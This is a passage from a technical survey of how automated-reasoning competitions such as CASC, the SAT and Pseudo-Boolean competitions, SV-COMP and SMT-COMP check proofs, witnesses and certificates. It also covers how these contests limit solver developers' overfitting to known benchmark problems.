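| 9 | s and John are created equal | 1, 3, 8 |
| 10 | s is John | 7, 8, 9 |
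| 11 | Contradiction | 4, 5, 8, 10 |

John has a single grade, so if s is John, that grade is both A and F, which line 5 rules out.

A structural check would reject several kinds of damage to this proof:

- Line 9 cites line 10, which makes the argument circular.
- Line 11 cites a line 12 that does not exist.
- Line 4 gives John a B, although the problem file has an F.
- The proof stops at line 10, before reaching a contradiction.

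If line 5 is removed from both the problem and the proof, so that line 11 cites only lines 4, 8 and 10, the conjecture no longer follows. John could be the only human, and "A" and "F" could be two names for the same grade. The structural check would still accept the proof, because every remaining line has a proper source, nothing is circular and the proof ends in a contradiction.

To catch the error, a checker has to test whether each line follows from its parents. GDV can do this too. According to TPTP's *Semantic Proof Verification*, it turns each step into a separate small problem, with the parents as axioms and the new line as the conjecture, and passes it to a prover that its users trust. In the damaged proof, the trusted prover would have to derive a contradiction from lines 4, 8 and 10, which no sound prover could do.

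GDV checks two kinds of step differently. The negation in line 7 does not follow from line 6, so GDV checks the relationship between them in reverse. Line 8 is a Skolemisation step, which replaces "there exists" with a new name. It does not follow from line 2, which does not contain s, so GDV has special checks for steps of this kind.

CASC's rules call for the structural checks but do not require these semantic ones. A panel member might notice the missing axiom in an eleven-line proof, but would be unlikely to notice it in one with thousands of lines.

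### Parents and step size

Under a new rule for 2026, Sutcliffe writes, each step must list exactly the parents it uses. If a step leaves out a parent it needs, the trusted prover will usually fail to confirm the step. A surplus parent is harder to detect and can hide a mistake. Suppose the problem still includes line 5, but a faulty prover derives the contradiction from lines 4, 8 and 10 alone. If it lists every earlier line as a parent, the trusted prover can use line 5 to fill the gap, and the faulty step passes.

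TPTP's documentation is less strict and calls for "a genuine effort" to leave out unnecessary parents. It allows a step that derives p(a) from p(a) and a = a, since a prover might have used the equation even though it didn't need to.

The organisers had measured something similar in 2011. For problems taken from Isabelle, they compared the number of axioms in each proof with the smallest number any prover had used. Proofs with fewer axioms are easier to replay in Isabelle. The prize was a visit of up to a week to the Isabelle group in Munich.

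CASC also introduced a measure called granularity in 2026. A proof's granularity is the largest number of parents that any of its steps has, and a prover's granularity is the average over the problems for which it printed a proof. The eleven-line proof has a granularity of 4 because line 11 has four parents. Splitting line 11 into smaller steps would reduce the figure to 3, since lines 9 and 10 have three parents each. A prover could also derive the contradiction in one step from the five axioms and line 7. That proof would have a granularity of 6 and would pass the structural check, but the trusted prover would have to solve the whole problem again.

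The panel considers the number of parents when it decides whether steps are small enough, but this measure does not directly affect the ranking. It is a rough guide to how hard a proof is to check. If a problem has only one axiom, a proof that reaches the contradiction in one step has just two parents, however difficult the problem is. The averages also cover different problems for different provers, so a weak prover that solves only easy ones may look better than a strong one.

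Nobody has yet set a limit on the size of a proof step. The rules have required "reasonably fine-grained" steps since at least 2011, and TPTP's documentation now has the note "TO BE DECIDED" beside this requirement. Proofs in ProoVer, the contest for proof checkers, are expected to have steps that a standard prover can check, which is a more useful test than counting a step's parent formulas.

### Why the steps are harder to check than in SAT

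A DRAT checker has to handle two rules, one for adding clauses and one for deleting them. The TPTP format, by contrast, does not standardise even the names of inference rules, because provers reason in different ways. Among the 2026 entrants, E derives new clauses from old ones, Connect++ builds a tree and closes its branches one at a time, and FindProof can translate a whole first-order problem into equations.

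The format has had to grow to accommodate them. *The TPTP Format for Clausal Connection Tableaux* (Sutcliffe, Holden and Baksys, 2026) adds a way to write down the trees that provers like Connect++ build. An older format for such proofs did not record the shape of the tree, so a checker could not tell whether every branch had been closed. Even an established prover's output may omit some of the reasoning. E, for example, sometimes combines several operations in one line and prints only the final result.

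Passing each step to another prover avoids the need for an agreed list of rules. *Practical Proof Checking* explains that this is feasible because a single step is much easier to prove than the original theorem, so a modest prover can often manage it. An LRAT checker follows the hints in the proof and soon accepts or rejects each step. But for first-order logic, no general method can decide whether one formula follows from others, so a trusted prover may run out of time on a valid step, and a timeout does not show whether the step is wrong or merely too large.

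The check also depends on the trusted prover being sound. *Semantic Derivation Verification* (Sutcliffe, 2006), which introduced GDV, notes that provers are complicated programs and may be unsound. Using one prover to check another reduces the risk of accepting a faulty proof but doesn't remove it, because both could be wrong about the same step. According to TPTP's *Implementation and Testing*, early tests of GDV found no errors in the library's existing solutions but did find errors that the testers had planted. No collection of faulty proofs was available at the time to test it on.

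One way to reduce this dependence is to check the trusted prover's work too. *Proof Verification with GDV and LambdaPi* (Sutcliffe, Blanqui and Burel, 2025) describes a chain in which GDV verifies a prover's output and produces evidence that a separate checker, LambdaPi, can confirm. This is similar to the two-stage chains for SAT, where a small checker does the final check, but CASC does not require such a chain.

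Many provers also call SAT solvers, which creates another gap. Connect++, for example, sometimes replaces the variables in its clauses with specific terms and runs CaDiCaL to check whether the result is unsatisfiable. CASC accepts an unsatisfiable set of such clauses as a solution, so confirming it requires running a SAT solver or asking for a proof. Under the 2026 rules, provers "should" rather than "must" include subproofs from external systems, although CaDiCaL has been able to write such proofs for years.

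### One proof system or a common format

The SAT Competition's approach gives a more reliable result, because a program checks whether each proof is valid. But it disadvantages methods that the accepted proof systems handle badly, as happened with symmetry breaking.

CASC lets a developer with an unusual method invent rules for it, describe them and compete immediately. Twenty-three systems took part in 2026, including several from independent researchers and one from an amateur programmer. Under the SAT Competition's standard, some of them would probably have had to wait until someone designed a proof system for their methods. However, acceptance at CASC depends partly on the judgement of three people, who cannot read every line of every proof.

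This weaker check does less harm in CASC than it would in the SAT Competition. The organisers already know that the conjectures in the theorem divisions are true, so accepting a faulty proof gives a prover an unearned point but doesn't lead anyone to believe a false theorem. Someone who uses the same prover on an open question doesn't know the answer in advance and would need at least GDV's semantic checks.

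CASC could also combine the two approaches by reporting which proofs a program has fully verified, without requiring verification for entry. The closing slides of the 2020 contest, *CASC-J10*, listed a plan to mark the first-order proofs that a separate checker, TESC, had verified, but the 2026 rules do not include such a mark.

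## What do competitions do when a full proof is too costly or has no standard format?

A competition that cannot require a proof from every entrant can still reward those who supply one, or ask for weaker evidence. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition runs tracks with and without proofs side by side. SV-COMP accepts partial evidence, which another verification tool has to complete. SMT-COMP checks some kinds of output but relies on comparing answers and on penalties when a solver only answers "unsatisfiable".

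### Two rankings for the same problems

The results slides of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) cover 492 decision problems, which ask whether any solution exists, and 585 optimisation problems, which ask for the best one. Each set has a plain track and a certified track. In a certified track, a solver has one hour of processor time per problem and may write up to 100 GB of proof in the VeriPB format. VeriPB and the verified checker CakePB then have five hours to check it. The organisers also rank solvers from the certified tracks in the plain tracks.

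The rules of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) set milder penalties than those of the SAT Competition. One wrong answer removes a solver from the ranking for that category. An invalid proof removes the solver only from the certified track, unless another solver shows that the answer itself was wrong. If the checkers run out of time or memory, the answer counts as uncertified.

The organisers published the certified rankings twice, with and without the uncertified answers. In the optimisation track, this changed the winner:

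| Solver | Certified answers | Uncertified answers | Rank by certified answers | Rank by all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roundingsat-opt | 317 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| roundingsat-satsuma-opt | 308 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| roundingsat-ihs | 281 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exact | 262 | 35 | 4 | 3 |

Writing proofs only slightly reduced the number of problems some solvers solved. Roundingsat-opt solved 321 problems without proofs and 318 with them, and the checkers confirmed 317 of those. Exact's total fell more, from 311 to 297, and the checkers confirmed only 262 of those.

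Local-PB won both plain tracks but did not enter either certified track. It solved 369 optimisation problems, 52 more than the best certified total. Producing proofs accounts for little of this gap, since roundingsat-opt solved 48 fewer problems than Local-PB even without producing them. But the only check on Local-PB's claims that no better solution exists has been to compare them with other results.

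A design like this puts little pressure on developers. Only eight solver versions entered the certified tracks, compared with 57 in the plain optimisation track and 47 in the plain decision track. In *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, Bjørner, Heule and colleagues report a June 2025 panel discussion at which Ciaran McCreesh argued that it should not be socially acceptable to claim a faster solver without proof logging. McCreesh added that a master's student had managed to add proof logging to one kind of graph solver.

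Storage was a problem even with so few entrants. The solvers wrote more than 5 TB of proofs, but only 700 GB belonged to runs that ended in "unsatisfiable" or an optimum, because a solver has to write its proof as it runs, before it is clear whether it will finish. The organisers wanted to run 16 jobs on each of ten machines. Each job could write 50 MB per second, so together they could write 8 GB per second. The file server could not keep up, so the organisers wrote a file system that compresses proofs in memory. It used the resources of three jobs on each machine.

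In the plain tracks, the organisers test every printed solution and compare the other answers. In 2026 they added an imaginary entrant, the "Best Known Results oracle solver", which represents every result in the contest's database. This catches a false "unsatisfiable" if any solver found a solution in an earlier year, but it doesn't help with new problems or old ones that nobody has solved.

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) is a results page for problems in which solvers may break some constraints for a penalty. It repeats the 2009 SAT Competition's warning that "unsatisfiable" answers are not reliable, and extends it to claims of optimality. The tracks for these problems have no certified version.

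### Witnesses for software

Proofs about ordinary programs are harder to standardise. In SV-COMP, tools called verifiers check whether a program has a given property, such as never reaching a particular error or always stopping, and answer "true" or "false". In most categories, a verifier must also write a witness, a partial certificate that helps another tool, called a validator, re-establish the result.

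Suppose a program sets x to 0, adds 2 for as long as x is below 10, and then requires x to equal 10. A correctness witness can state an invariant, a fact that holds every time the program reaches the start of the loop. Here a useful one is "x is even and at most 10". The validator then has three things to prove:

- The invariant holds at the start, because 0 is even and at most 10.
- Each pass preserves it, because an even number below 10 is at most 8, and adding 2 gives an even number no larger than 10.
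- It implies the property, because the loop stops only when x is at least 10, and the invariant says that x is at most 10.

The verifier had to find the invariant, which is often the hard part. The validator only has to confirm it, but must work out the three arguments itself because the witness, unlike an LRAT proof, doesn't spell them out.

If x came from the user instead, the program could fail. Starting from 1, x would go through the odd numbers and stop at 11. A violation witness could record the input 1, and a validator could follow the program from there to the failure.

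### How SV-COMP scores a witness

Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report on a contest with 36,402 C tasks and 1,731 Java tasks. A verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per task. A validator had 90 seconds for a violation witness and five minutes for a correctness witness. The points were:

| Verifier's answer | Correct, with any required witness confirmed | Correct, but a required witness not confirmed | Wrong |
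|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | +2 | 0 | −32 |
| "False" | +1 | 0 | −16 |

For both "true" and "false", the penalty for a wrong answer is 16 times the reward for a correct one. If p is the probability that "true" is wrong, and a validator is sure to confirm a correct answer, the average score is 2(1 − p) − 32p = 2 − 34p, which is positive only if p is below 1/17, or about 6 per cent. The threshold for "false" is the same. If a verifier's witnesses often go unconfirmed, its probability of error must be lower still, because the average reward is smaller and the penalty is unchanged.

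These penalties can outweigh a tool's correct answers. Infer, an older entrant that the organisers still run without its developers' support, scored −131,447 in a category where the maximum was 23,331. The verifier iekke still came third in the concurrency category despite 44 false alarms and 22 wrong claims of correctness, because it also solved 2,473 tasks.

The organisers know the expected answer to each task, so they can detect a wrong verdict without a witness. The witness guards against correct answers that lack support, such as a lucky guess or the right result from a faulty argument. The hardware model checker that Brayton suspected of earning a point through a bug would have had trouble producing a witness.

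Beyer and Strejček give no overall share of confirmed results, but their figures for the medallists show how many correct answers earned points:

| Category | Verifier | Rank | Correct answers | Earned points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All C tasks | UAutomizer | 1 | 17,286 | 16,550 | 96% |
| All C tasks | CPAchecker | 2 | 22,562 | 21,632 | 96% |
| All C tasks | Symbiotic | 3 | 16,505 | 16,158 | 98% |
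| Reachability in C | CPAchecker | 1 | 8,418 | 8,053 | 96% |
| Reachability in C | ESBMC-kind | 2 | 9,729 | 7,273 | 75% |
| Reachability in C | Symbiotic | 3 | 4,287 | 4,080 | 95% |

The shares overstate how often validators confirmed a witness, because they include answers that needed none, but they still show how much the rule can matter. In the reachability category, ESBMC-kind gave no wrong answers and 1,311 more correct ones than CPAchecker, but it came second because no validator confirmed 2,456 of its answers. It would probably have won if they had all counted. Those answers may have had poor witnesses, or good ones that were too hard for the validators, and the scoring doesn't distinguish between the two.

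### Where a bare "true" still counts

For many properties, SV-COMP has no usable correctness witness, so a "true" answer earns its two points whenever it matches the expected result. In 2026 this applied to memory safety, memory cleanup, data races and termination, to Java programs and programs with parallel threads, and to reachability tasks with arrays, floating-point numbers or complex data structures in memory. Formats existed for some of these, but so few validators could read them that the organisers ran the checks without counting the results.

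In all the regular categories, "false" answers needed a confirmed witness. Describing one failing run is easier than explaining why every run is safe.

In 2026, the organisers also cut the time for checking correctness witnesses from 15 minutes to five. They wanted verifiers to write witnesses that are much easier to check than the task is to solve. Under the old limit, a validator had as much time as the verifier and could sometimes verify the program again with little help from the witness.

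### Validators are verifiers too

Unlike a small LRAT checker, an SV-COMP validator has to parse C code, model memory and integer overflow, and prove facts about loops, often using an SMT solver. Seven validators, including CPAchecker, UAutomizer and Goblint, also competed as verifiers under the same names.

A confirmed witness is therefore weaker evidence than a proof. Only one validator has to confirm it, and if the verifier and validator share code, they may also share a mistake. Both can also implement the same wrong interpretation of the programming language. Beyer and Strejček describe clear formal semantics as "painfully missing" for C and Java. The contest has begun to test SV-LIB, a new format with precisely defined semantics.

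Since 2023, SV-COMP has tested the validators in a track of their own. In 2026 it used 229,118 witnesses that verifiers had written for C programs and 135 that people had written by hand. The organisers know the right verdict for the handmade witnesses, and a validator should reject any witness that came with a wrong answer. For the rest, they use the validators' majority verdict, provided that at least two validators reach a verdict and at least 75 per cent of those agree. A three-to-one split is therefore enough, but a witness with a two-to-one split doesn't count.

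By this standard, even the medallists made errors, though rarely. UAutomizer reached a verdict on 74,061 correctness witnesses and wrongly confirmed 11. CPAchecker reached a verdict on 23,916 violation witnesses in the newer formats, wrongly confirming eight and wrongly rejecting 131. Beyer and Strejček caution that these counts may not be fully objective because they depend on the vote. If most validators made the same mistake, it would count as the right answer.

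Validation also took a lot of computation. In the final run, the verifiers used nine years of processor time and the validators used another eight, mostly because the organisers ran many validators on each witness.

A validator requires less trust if it also produces a proof. *CHC Model Validation with Proof Guarantees* (2024) describes this approach for constrained Horn clauses, formulas that can encode questions about programs. When a solver supplies a model, a validator checks the model and writes a proof of its verdict, which a separate proof checker can examine. At the time, nobody could check the proofs that these solvers wrote when no model existed.

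### What SMT-COMP checks

SMT solvers handle formulas about numbers, arrays, text and other data. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets out five tracks. None requires proofs, but two require more than a verdict.

In the Model-Validation Track, a solver that answers "satisfiable" must also give a model, which is a value for every symbol the problem declares. The program Dolmen substitutes these values into the problem's formulas and checks whether they are true. A model that fails this check counts as an error. The track excludes formulas with "for all" or "there exists", where substitution alone may not be enough to check the model.

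In the Unsat-Core Track, solvers are given an unsatisfiable problem and try to find a smaller set of its conditions that is still unsatisfiable. Suppose a problem has 1,000 conditions, including x > 5 and x < 3. These two contradict each other, so a solver that returns only them scores 998, the number of conditions it removed.

An unsat core shows where the contradiction lies, but it doesn't prove that there is one. Another solver has to decide whether the core is unsatisfiable, which is often easier than deciding the full problem if the core is small. The organisers take a vote among entrants that made no errors in the matching division of the main track, and they accept the core if more of them answer "unsatisfiable" than "satisfiable". One "unsatisfiable" answer is enough if all the other solvers run out of time.

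In SMT-COMP's main track, called Single Query, solvers only have to give a verdict. If the organisers know the right answer, they compare it with the solver's. If they don't, they treat any answer as correct unless reliable solvers give different answers, in which case they drop the problem. A false "unsatisfiable" therefore earns a point if no other solver answers the problem. *SMT-COMP 2023* (Bromberger, Hoenicke and Bobot, 2023) reports that 50,411 of that year's 227,938 problems had no known answer. Solvers disagreed on 300, and developers confirmed that their solvers were at fault. Ten solvers had such faults, although one only printed its unsat cores wrongly.

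SMT-COMP severely penalizes the errors it does catch. In each division, a solver with fewer errors ranks above one with more, however many problems each has solved. In the overall ranking, before an adjustment for division size, a perfect division is worth 1 and a division with any error is worth −2. Winterer and colleagues note that a solver able to answer every problem in a division should still enter if its chance of making an error there is below 1/3.

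The 1/3 chance applies to a whole division, whereas SV-COMP's 1/17 applies to a single answer. In a division of 1,000 problems with independent errors, a 1/3 chance of at least one wrong answer corresponds to about one wrong answer in 2,500. The rule is therefore stricter than SV-COMP's, but it has no effect on errors that nobody notices.

### Why SMT-COMP still has no compulsory proofs

The first SMT-COMP, in 2005, offered separate recognition to solvers that produced proofs or models, and a panel judged whether each team's format was simple enough to check. Entrants had to produce this evidence only in a separate run, because the proofs could be enormous.

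SMT-COMP tried again in 2022 with a Proof Exhibition Track, which let each team choose a proof format and bring its own checker. Besides "valid" and "invalid", a checker could return "holey" if the proof seemed right but contained steps it had not checked. The organisers gave no scores because they had not defined what a valid proof was. Four solvers took part in 2023, and the runs lasted 18 days and produced 830 GB of data. Bromberger and colleagues hoped the experience would lead to a proper proof track, but the 2026 contest did not have one.

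The exhibition's results varied greatly with the type of data. SMT-COMP's *QF_UF (Proof Exhibition Track)* (2023) covers one of the simplest logics, whose formulas contain functions known only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. There, cvc5-lfsc, a version of the solver cvc5, succeeded on 1,051 of 1,090 problems. Fixed-length binary numbers made the task much harder. The same solver succeeded on only 69 of 172 problems in SMT-COMP's *QF_UFBV (Proof Exhibition Track)* (2023), and nearly all the failures were timeouts. When problems combined these numbers with arrays and quantifiers, it succeeded on 44 of 485, according to SMT-COMP's *ABV (Proof Exhibition Track)* (2023). None of those failures was a timeout, which suggests that cvc5 gave up or could not justify some of its steps.

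Much of the difficulty comes from the number of theories, which are the rules for each type of data. A SAT solver reasons almost entirely about clauses, while an SMT solver also has to detect, for example, that x > y, y > z and z > x cannot all hold. Each theory needs its own proof rules, and solvers combine several theories in one problem. Haniel Barbosa, who works on cvc5, told the 2025 panel that SMT solvers run about 30 procedures that are each as hard as SAT solving.

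Preprocessing is another obstacle. Before the main search, a solver makes many small simplifications to the problem, and a mistake in one can make the rest of the proof worthless. Suppose a solver simplifies 2x = 6 to x = 3. This is correct for ordinary integers, but in 8-bit arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after 255, x = 131 is also a solution, because 262 − 256 = 6. If the problem also requires x > 100, the original has a solution and the simplified version has none. A correct proof that the simplified version has no solution would then support a false answer about the original. Bjørner and colleagues describe methods that save work by logging only the main search and leaving the preprocessing unchecked, and newer work that adds the missing proofs.

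Developers have overcome many of these problems in cvc5. In 2025 Andrew Reynolds reported that all its mainstream features could produce complete proofs, which a separate checker, Ethos, could confirm. Ethos has about 10,000 lines of C++ and relies on about 6,500 lines of definitions for cvc5's proof rules. People have to trust those rules as well as the code, and Bjørner and colleagues point out that it is hard even to show that such a large system of rules is free of contradictions. Problems remain in other areas. For formulas that multiply real variables together, Erika Ábrahám described a solution to the certificate problem as still out of reach.

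One solver's success with proofs does not give a contest a common format. Barbosa doubted that other teams would accept the "immense pain" of adding proof support, as cvc5's team had, and suggested less detailed proofs. Requiring proofs now would favour cvc5 and might exclude many of its rivals. It would also add computation to a contest that used almost ten years of processor time in 2025 and had to cut its number of problems in 2026. AI agents like those that wrote Philipp's checkers may make it easier to add proof support.

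### Hardware, termination and counting

The hardware model checking contest uses a kind of certificate that takes less work than a full proof. Since 2024, every entrant in its track for single safety properties has had to provide one, according to Armin Biere's talk in the report by Bjørner and colleagues. To show that a circuit can never reach a forbidden state, the model checker produces a second circuit that simulates the original, with an invariant that rules out the forbidden state. A SAT solver can check both the simulation and the invariant.

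This resembles a correctness witness in SV-COMP, but a circuit has a fixed number of bits and an exact meaning, so the checks become ordinary SAT problems. The SAT solver could also write proofs of its answers for a verified checker. Biere reported that producing and checking the certificates took little computation, and that the 2024 winner outperformed the earlier state of the art even though it had to write them.

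In the termination competition, tools try to determine whether programs always stop. A common way to prove that a program stops is to assign each state a measure that gets smaller with every step and cannot shrink forever. The competition has long had certified categories, mainly for term rewriting, where a program is a list of replacement rules. In these categories, tools write their proofs in a shared format, and CeTA, a checker that researchers proved correct in Isabelle, checks them. The ordinary categories remain open to tools whose methods CeTA doesn't cover.

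Model counting means finding how many satisfying assignments a formula has. The formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) has exactly two. Listing them shows that there are at least two, but a proof of the count must also show that there are no others. When the count has twenty digits, even listing them is impossible. In a method by Randal Bryant and colleagues, the solver rewrites the formula in a form whose satisfying assignments are easy to count and proves that the two forms are equivalent. They have built verified checkers for these proofs in Lean and HOL4. Fichte and colleagues report that the organisers of the Model Counting Competition planned to introduce certificates in 2026 or later.

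The table orders the main designs by how much evidence they require for the hard answer ("unsatisfiable", "optimal" or "safe"), from a full proof to none:

| Design | Evidence from the entrant | How the contest checks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Boolean certified tracks | Full proof | Verified checker | Some proofs are too slow to check, and the overall winner need not enter |
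| Termination, certified categories | Full proof | Verified checker | Tools can compete without proofs in other categories |
| Hardware model checking, single safety properties | Second circuit with an invariant | SAT solver | The SAT solver may be wrong unless it also writes proofs |
| SMT-COMP proof exhibition, 2022–2023 | Proof in the team's own format | The team's own checker | Proofs may have unchecked steps, and the checker may be faulty |
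| SV-COMP with correctness witnesses | Invariants | At least one validator | The validator is a large program and may share the verifier's mistakes |
| SMT-COMP unsat cores | Smaller unsatisfiable problem | Vote among other solvers | Several solvers may be wrong together |
| SV-COMP without correctness witnesses | None | Expected answer, with a penalty of 32 points | A lucky guess earns full points |
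| SMT-COMP main track and Pseudo-Boolean plain tracks | None | Known results and other entrants' answers, with penalties | A false answer that nobody contradicts counts as a success |

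## How do competitions stop entrants from tuning to the test?

A checked proof shows that a solver's answer to one problem is correct, but not how the solver will do on the next problem. A developer could take the 400 problems of last year's contest, spend months solving them, and store every assignment and proof inside a new solver. The solver would answer those 400 problems almost instantly, and the strictest verified checker would accept every proof, but the solver would be useless on any other problem.

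Few developers would cheat so openly. Overfitting is more common. It means tuning a system to the test problems so that its score overstates its performance on new ones, and it can happen without any bad intent. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a solver on 100 hard problems, and each version has an even chance of solving each problem. The versions are equally good and solve 50 problems on average, but the luckiest will solve about 62. The developer keeps that version, which then solves about 50 of 100 new, similar problems.

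Solver developers tune on old contest problems. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) describes one set, drawn from the 2009 and 2012 SAT contests, that they widely used for this purpose. A contest that reused such problems would partly measure how long each team had worked on them.

### Problems from an unreleased library

Developers also tune their provers on the TPTP, CASC's problem library. In the system descriptions Sutcliffe collected for the 2026 contest, the entry for the prover E reports tests of about 1,615 search strategies on various versions of the library. E now contains 420 of those strategies.

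To confront provers with something new, CASC uses a version of the library that comes out only after the contest has started. This version still includes many old problems, so the organisers do not simply draw from it at random. Their selection works like this:

- They exclude problems that somebody designed to suit or to defeat a particular prover.
- They prefer problems with a difficulty rating between 0.21 and 0.99. Most provers can solve the problems below this range, and no known prover has solved those rated 1.00.
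- They limit the number of problems from each of the library's lists of "very similar problems".
- They pick new problems first, until these fill half of the category or run out.
- Within these limits, a program draws the problems at random, starting from a number (the seed) that the competition panel supplies.

The same seed always produces the same draw. If the organiser chose the seed, an entrant could suspect them of trying many seeds and keeping the one that suited a favourite.

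The limit on similar problems has a simple formula. If a category needs N problems and there are L large lists of similar ones, each list may supply at most N/(L + 1). Here is an example with 120 problems to choose and three large lists, so that each list may supply at most 120/4 = 30:

| | List A | List B | List C | On no list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems available | 50 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
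| Old problems available | 150 | 80 | 60 | 240 | 530 |
| New problems chosen | 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Old problems chosen | 0 | up to 30 | up to 30 | at least 10 | 70 |

The target is 60 new problems, but the selection stops at 50 because List A has reached its limit and the 20 new problems outside List A are already in. The remaining 70 problems are therefore old.

With this many old problems, a prover that had memorised solutions could still win. Suppose it solves all 70 old problems and 20 of the 50 new ones, for a total of 90. A prover with better general methods that solves 70 per cent of both kinds would score 84. It would lead by 35 to 20 on the new problems, but CASC ranks provers by the combined total.

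CASC has two further defences against this. One is to change how each problem looks before the contest. The organisers strip out the comments, shuffle the order of the formulas, swap the two sides of some equations and turn some implications round. Sutcliffe says this is meant to prevent any advantage from the way the library presents a problem, but it also makes a stored problem harder to recognise. A prover could still look for an unusual combination of symbol names, because the organisers don't rename the symbols.

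The other defence is to ban tuning to individual problems. Provers may not store information about individual problems or their solutions, or choose a strategy because it worked on a particular problem. Developers may use machine learning if the result generalises and they explain the training. The rules also include a catch-all, "No cheating is allowed", and the panel can disqualify a prover it considers too specific.

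The line between general and specific methods is not sharp. E sorts problems into classes by features such as the number of clauses, and for each class it uses the strategies that solved the most past problems. This is a general method as long as the classes are large. If a class contained a single library problem, E would in effect have stored a strategy for that problem. The amateur-built prover Drodi also learns from TPTP problems. Its developer has it store general features, such as how many arguments a function takes, rather than function names, so that what it learns can apply to other problems.

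### How new does a problem have to be?

Unlike CASC, some contests give developers time to work on new problems before they compete. *Call for Benchmarks 2026* (2026), from the maintainers of SMT-LIB, the problem library for SMT solvers, says that new problems used to arrive about a month before the final deadline for solvers, which left developers too little time to improve their solvers on them. The maintainers now aim to publish new problems well in advance. This makes sense if the contest is meant to produce solvers that handle its users' problems well, but it makes a high score weaker evidence about other kinds of problems.

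The competition for confluence tools has used secret problems. These tools decide whether the order in which a system applies its replacement rules can affect the final result. In 2026 the competition gave an award to infChecker, the entrant that had solved the most problems tagged as secret in earlier editions (Confluence Competition, 2026).

New problems may not be enough to prevent tuning in planning competitions. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as delivering parcels with a fleet of trucks. The types of objects and the permitted actions make up a domain. An organiser can easily produce another parcel problem by drawing a new map, but a developer who has seen the domain may already have tuned the program to trucks and parcels. At the October 2025 seminar that Fichte and colleagues report on, Malte Helmert explained that the main difficulty in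 planning is adapting to unseen domains. A domain is "effectively burned" once a competition has used it and people know it.

This standard takes a lot of work to meet, because the organisers have to invent new kinds of problem for each contest. Helmert called that one of the main challenges of running the competition. The planning competition's classical branch held only nine editions between 1998 and 2023. In its first ten years, developers could tune their programs while the organisers were releasing the problems, but the organisers tightened the rules in 2008.

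### Problems supplied by the entrants

The SAT Competition gets many of its new problems from the entrants. Its 2026 rules require each Main Track team to submit 20 problems that no earlier competition has used. At least ten must be "interesting", which means that the old solver MiniSat cannot solve them within a minute but the team's own solver can solve them within an hour. SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* also requires a one- or two-page description of where the problems came from and how the team generated them.

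Each team knows the problems it submitted but not those of its rivals, so tuning a solver to those few familiar problems gains little on the rest. The teams also supply new problems every year, so the organisers don't have to write them.

"Unseen" only means unseen in earlier contests, so a team can still tune its solver to the 20 problems it submits. To count as "interesting", these should be problems that the solver can already handle within an hour. The contest allows 5,000 seconds, so on similar hardware the team can expect to solve them there too. The most useful problem for a team to submit would be one that its own solver finishes and its rivals' solvers do not. Since last year's source code is public, a team could look for such problems by running its rivals' old solvers.

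A few well-chosen problems could affect the result. In a contest of 400 problems, suppose one solver takes 1,000 seconds on a problem and another fails, which counts as 10,000 seconds. This changes the gap between their average scores by 9,000/400 = 22.5 seconds. In the results that Codel and colleagues published for the 2025 Main Track, the winner led the runner-up by 159 seconds. Seven such problems would change the gap by about that much.

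The organisers limit each team's influence on the problem set by using at most 20 of its problems, or 5 per cent of a 400-problem set. Every team has the same opportunity to submit problems, so their individual preferences should partly cancel out, but preferences that many teams share will not. Many teams enter modified versions of Kissat or CaDiCaL. When these teams pick problems that their own solvers can finish, the set probably favours this family of solvers and puts completely different kinds at a disadvantage.

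Only 184 of the 400 problems in 2025 were new submissions. Another 116 were older submissions that no contest had used, and the remaining 100 came from the Anniversary Track.

PB26's *Benchmarks selection* describes how the Pseudo-Boolean Competition chose its problems in 2026. The competition also caps each submitter's share at 5 per cent so that nobody has too much influence on the results. A program draws the same number of problems from each group of similar ones where it can, usually 10 or 15. The organisers published the program and its seed so that anyone can repeat the draw. The SAT Competition (2026) announced the release of its own selection script on 17 March, a month before the deadline for submitting problems.

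Easy problems also weaken a contest because they do not distinguish between entrants. The Pseudo-Boolean organisers called a problem easy if every solver in a small representative group could solve it within 60 seconds. Of the 20,906 available decision problems, 7,430 were easy. The organisers limited easy problems to 20 per cent of the selection, although they did not test the newest submissions.

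Their check for duplicates is weaker. It compares digital fingerprints of the files, so it misses copies with renamed variables or reordered constraints. A team could submit such a copy, on purpose or by accident, and have it treated as new. The Global Benchmark Database, a tool that SAT organisers use, can now group problems that differ only in these ways.

### Portfolios, variants and source code

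A developer can also exploit known problems by combining other people's solvers into what researchers call a portfolio. Suppose solvers A and B each solve 250 of 400 problems, and 200 of these are the same. A program that always picked the right one to run could solve 300, which is 50 more than either alone, without any new method of reasoning. A portfolio usually chooses a solver based on features of the formula and each solver's past results on similar problems, so it works best when the contest resembles earlier ones.

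The SAT Competition bans "pure portfolios", which combine core solvers from different groups of authors. A team may combine different methods, such as clause learning and local search, or several solvers that it wrote entirely itself. The Cloud Track has no such limits. CASC is more flexible and discourages provers that rely on other provers "without adding value". CSI++, which competed in 2026, runs its own reasoning program together with another prover such as E. If neither succeeds alone, CSI++ passes some of the clauses it has derived to the other prover, which continues the search.

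Limits on entries reduce a team's chance of winning by submitting many variants of a solver and getting lucky with one. In the earlier example with 100 hard problems, the best of 20 equally good variants would solve about 59 on average, and the best of four would solve about 55. Real variants of one solver tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so the advantage is usually smaller, but it could still matter because leads can be small. The lead in the 2025 Main Track was only six problems. The SAT Competition allows each author at most four ordinary entries in the Main Track, two in the Parallel Track and one in the Cloud Track. It counts the same program with different command-line options as a different solver. CASC sets no fixed limit but may ask a team to withdraw variants.

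Near-copies also make it hard to measure how much each solver contributes. Lars Kotthoff proposed using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that, in a simple case, divides the credit for each problem equally among the solvers that solved it. Suppose A and B are near-copies that solve the same ten problems, while C solves only two others. A plain count gives A and B ten points each and C two. If solvers get points only for problems that would go unsolved without them, A and B get nothing, although the field needs one of them to solve those ten problems. The Shapley value gives A and B five points each and C two.

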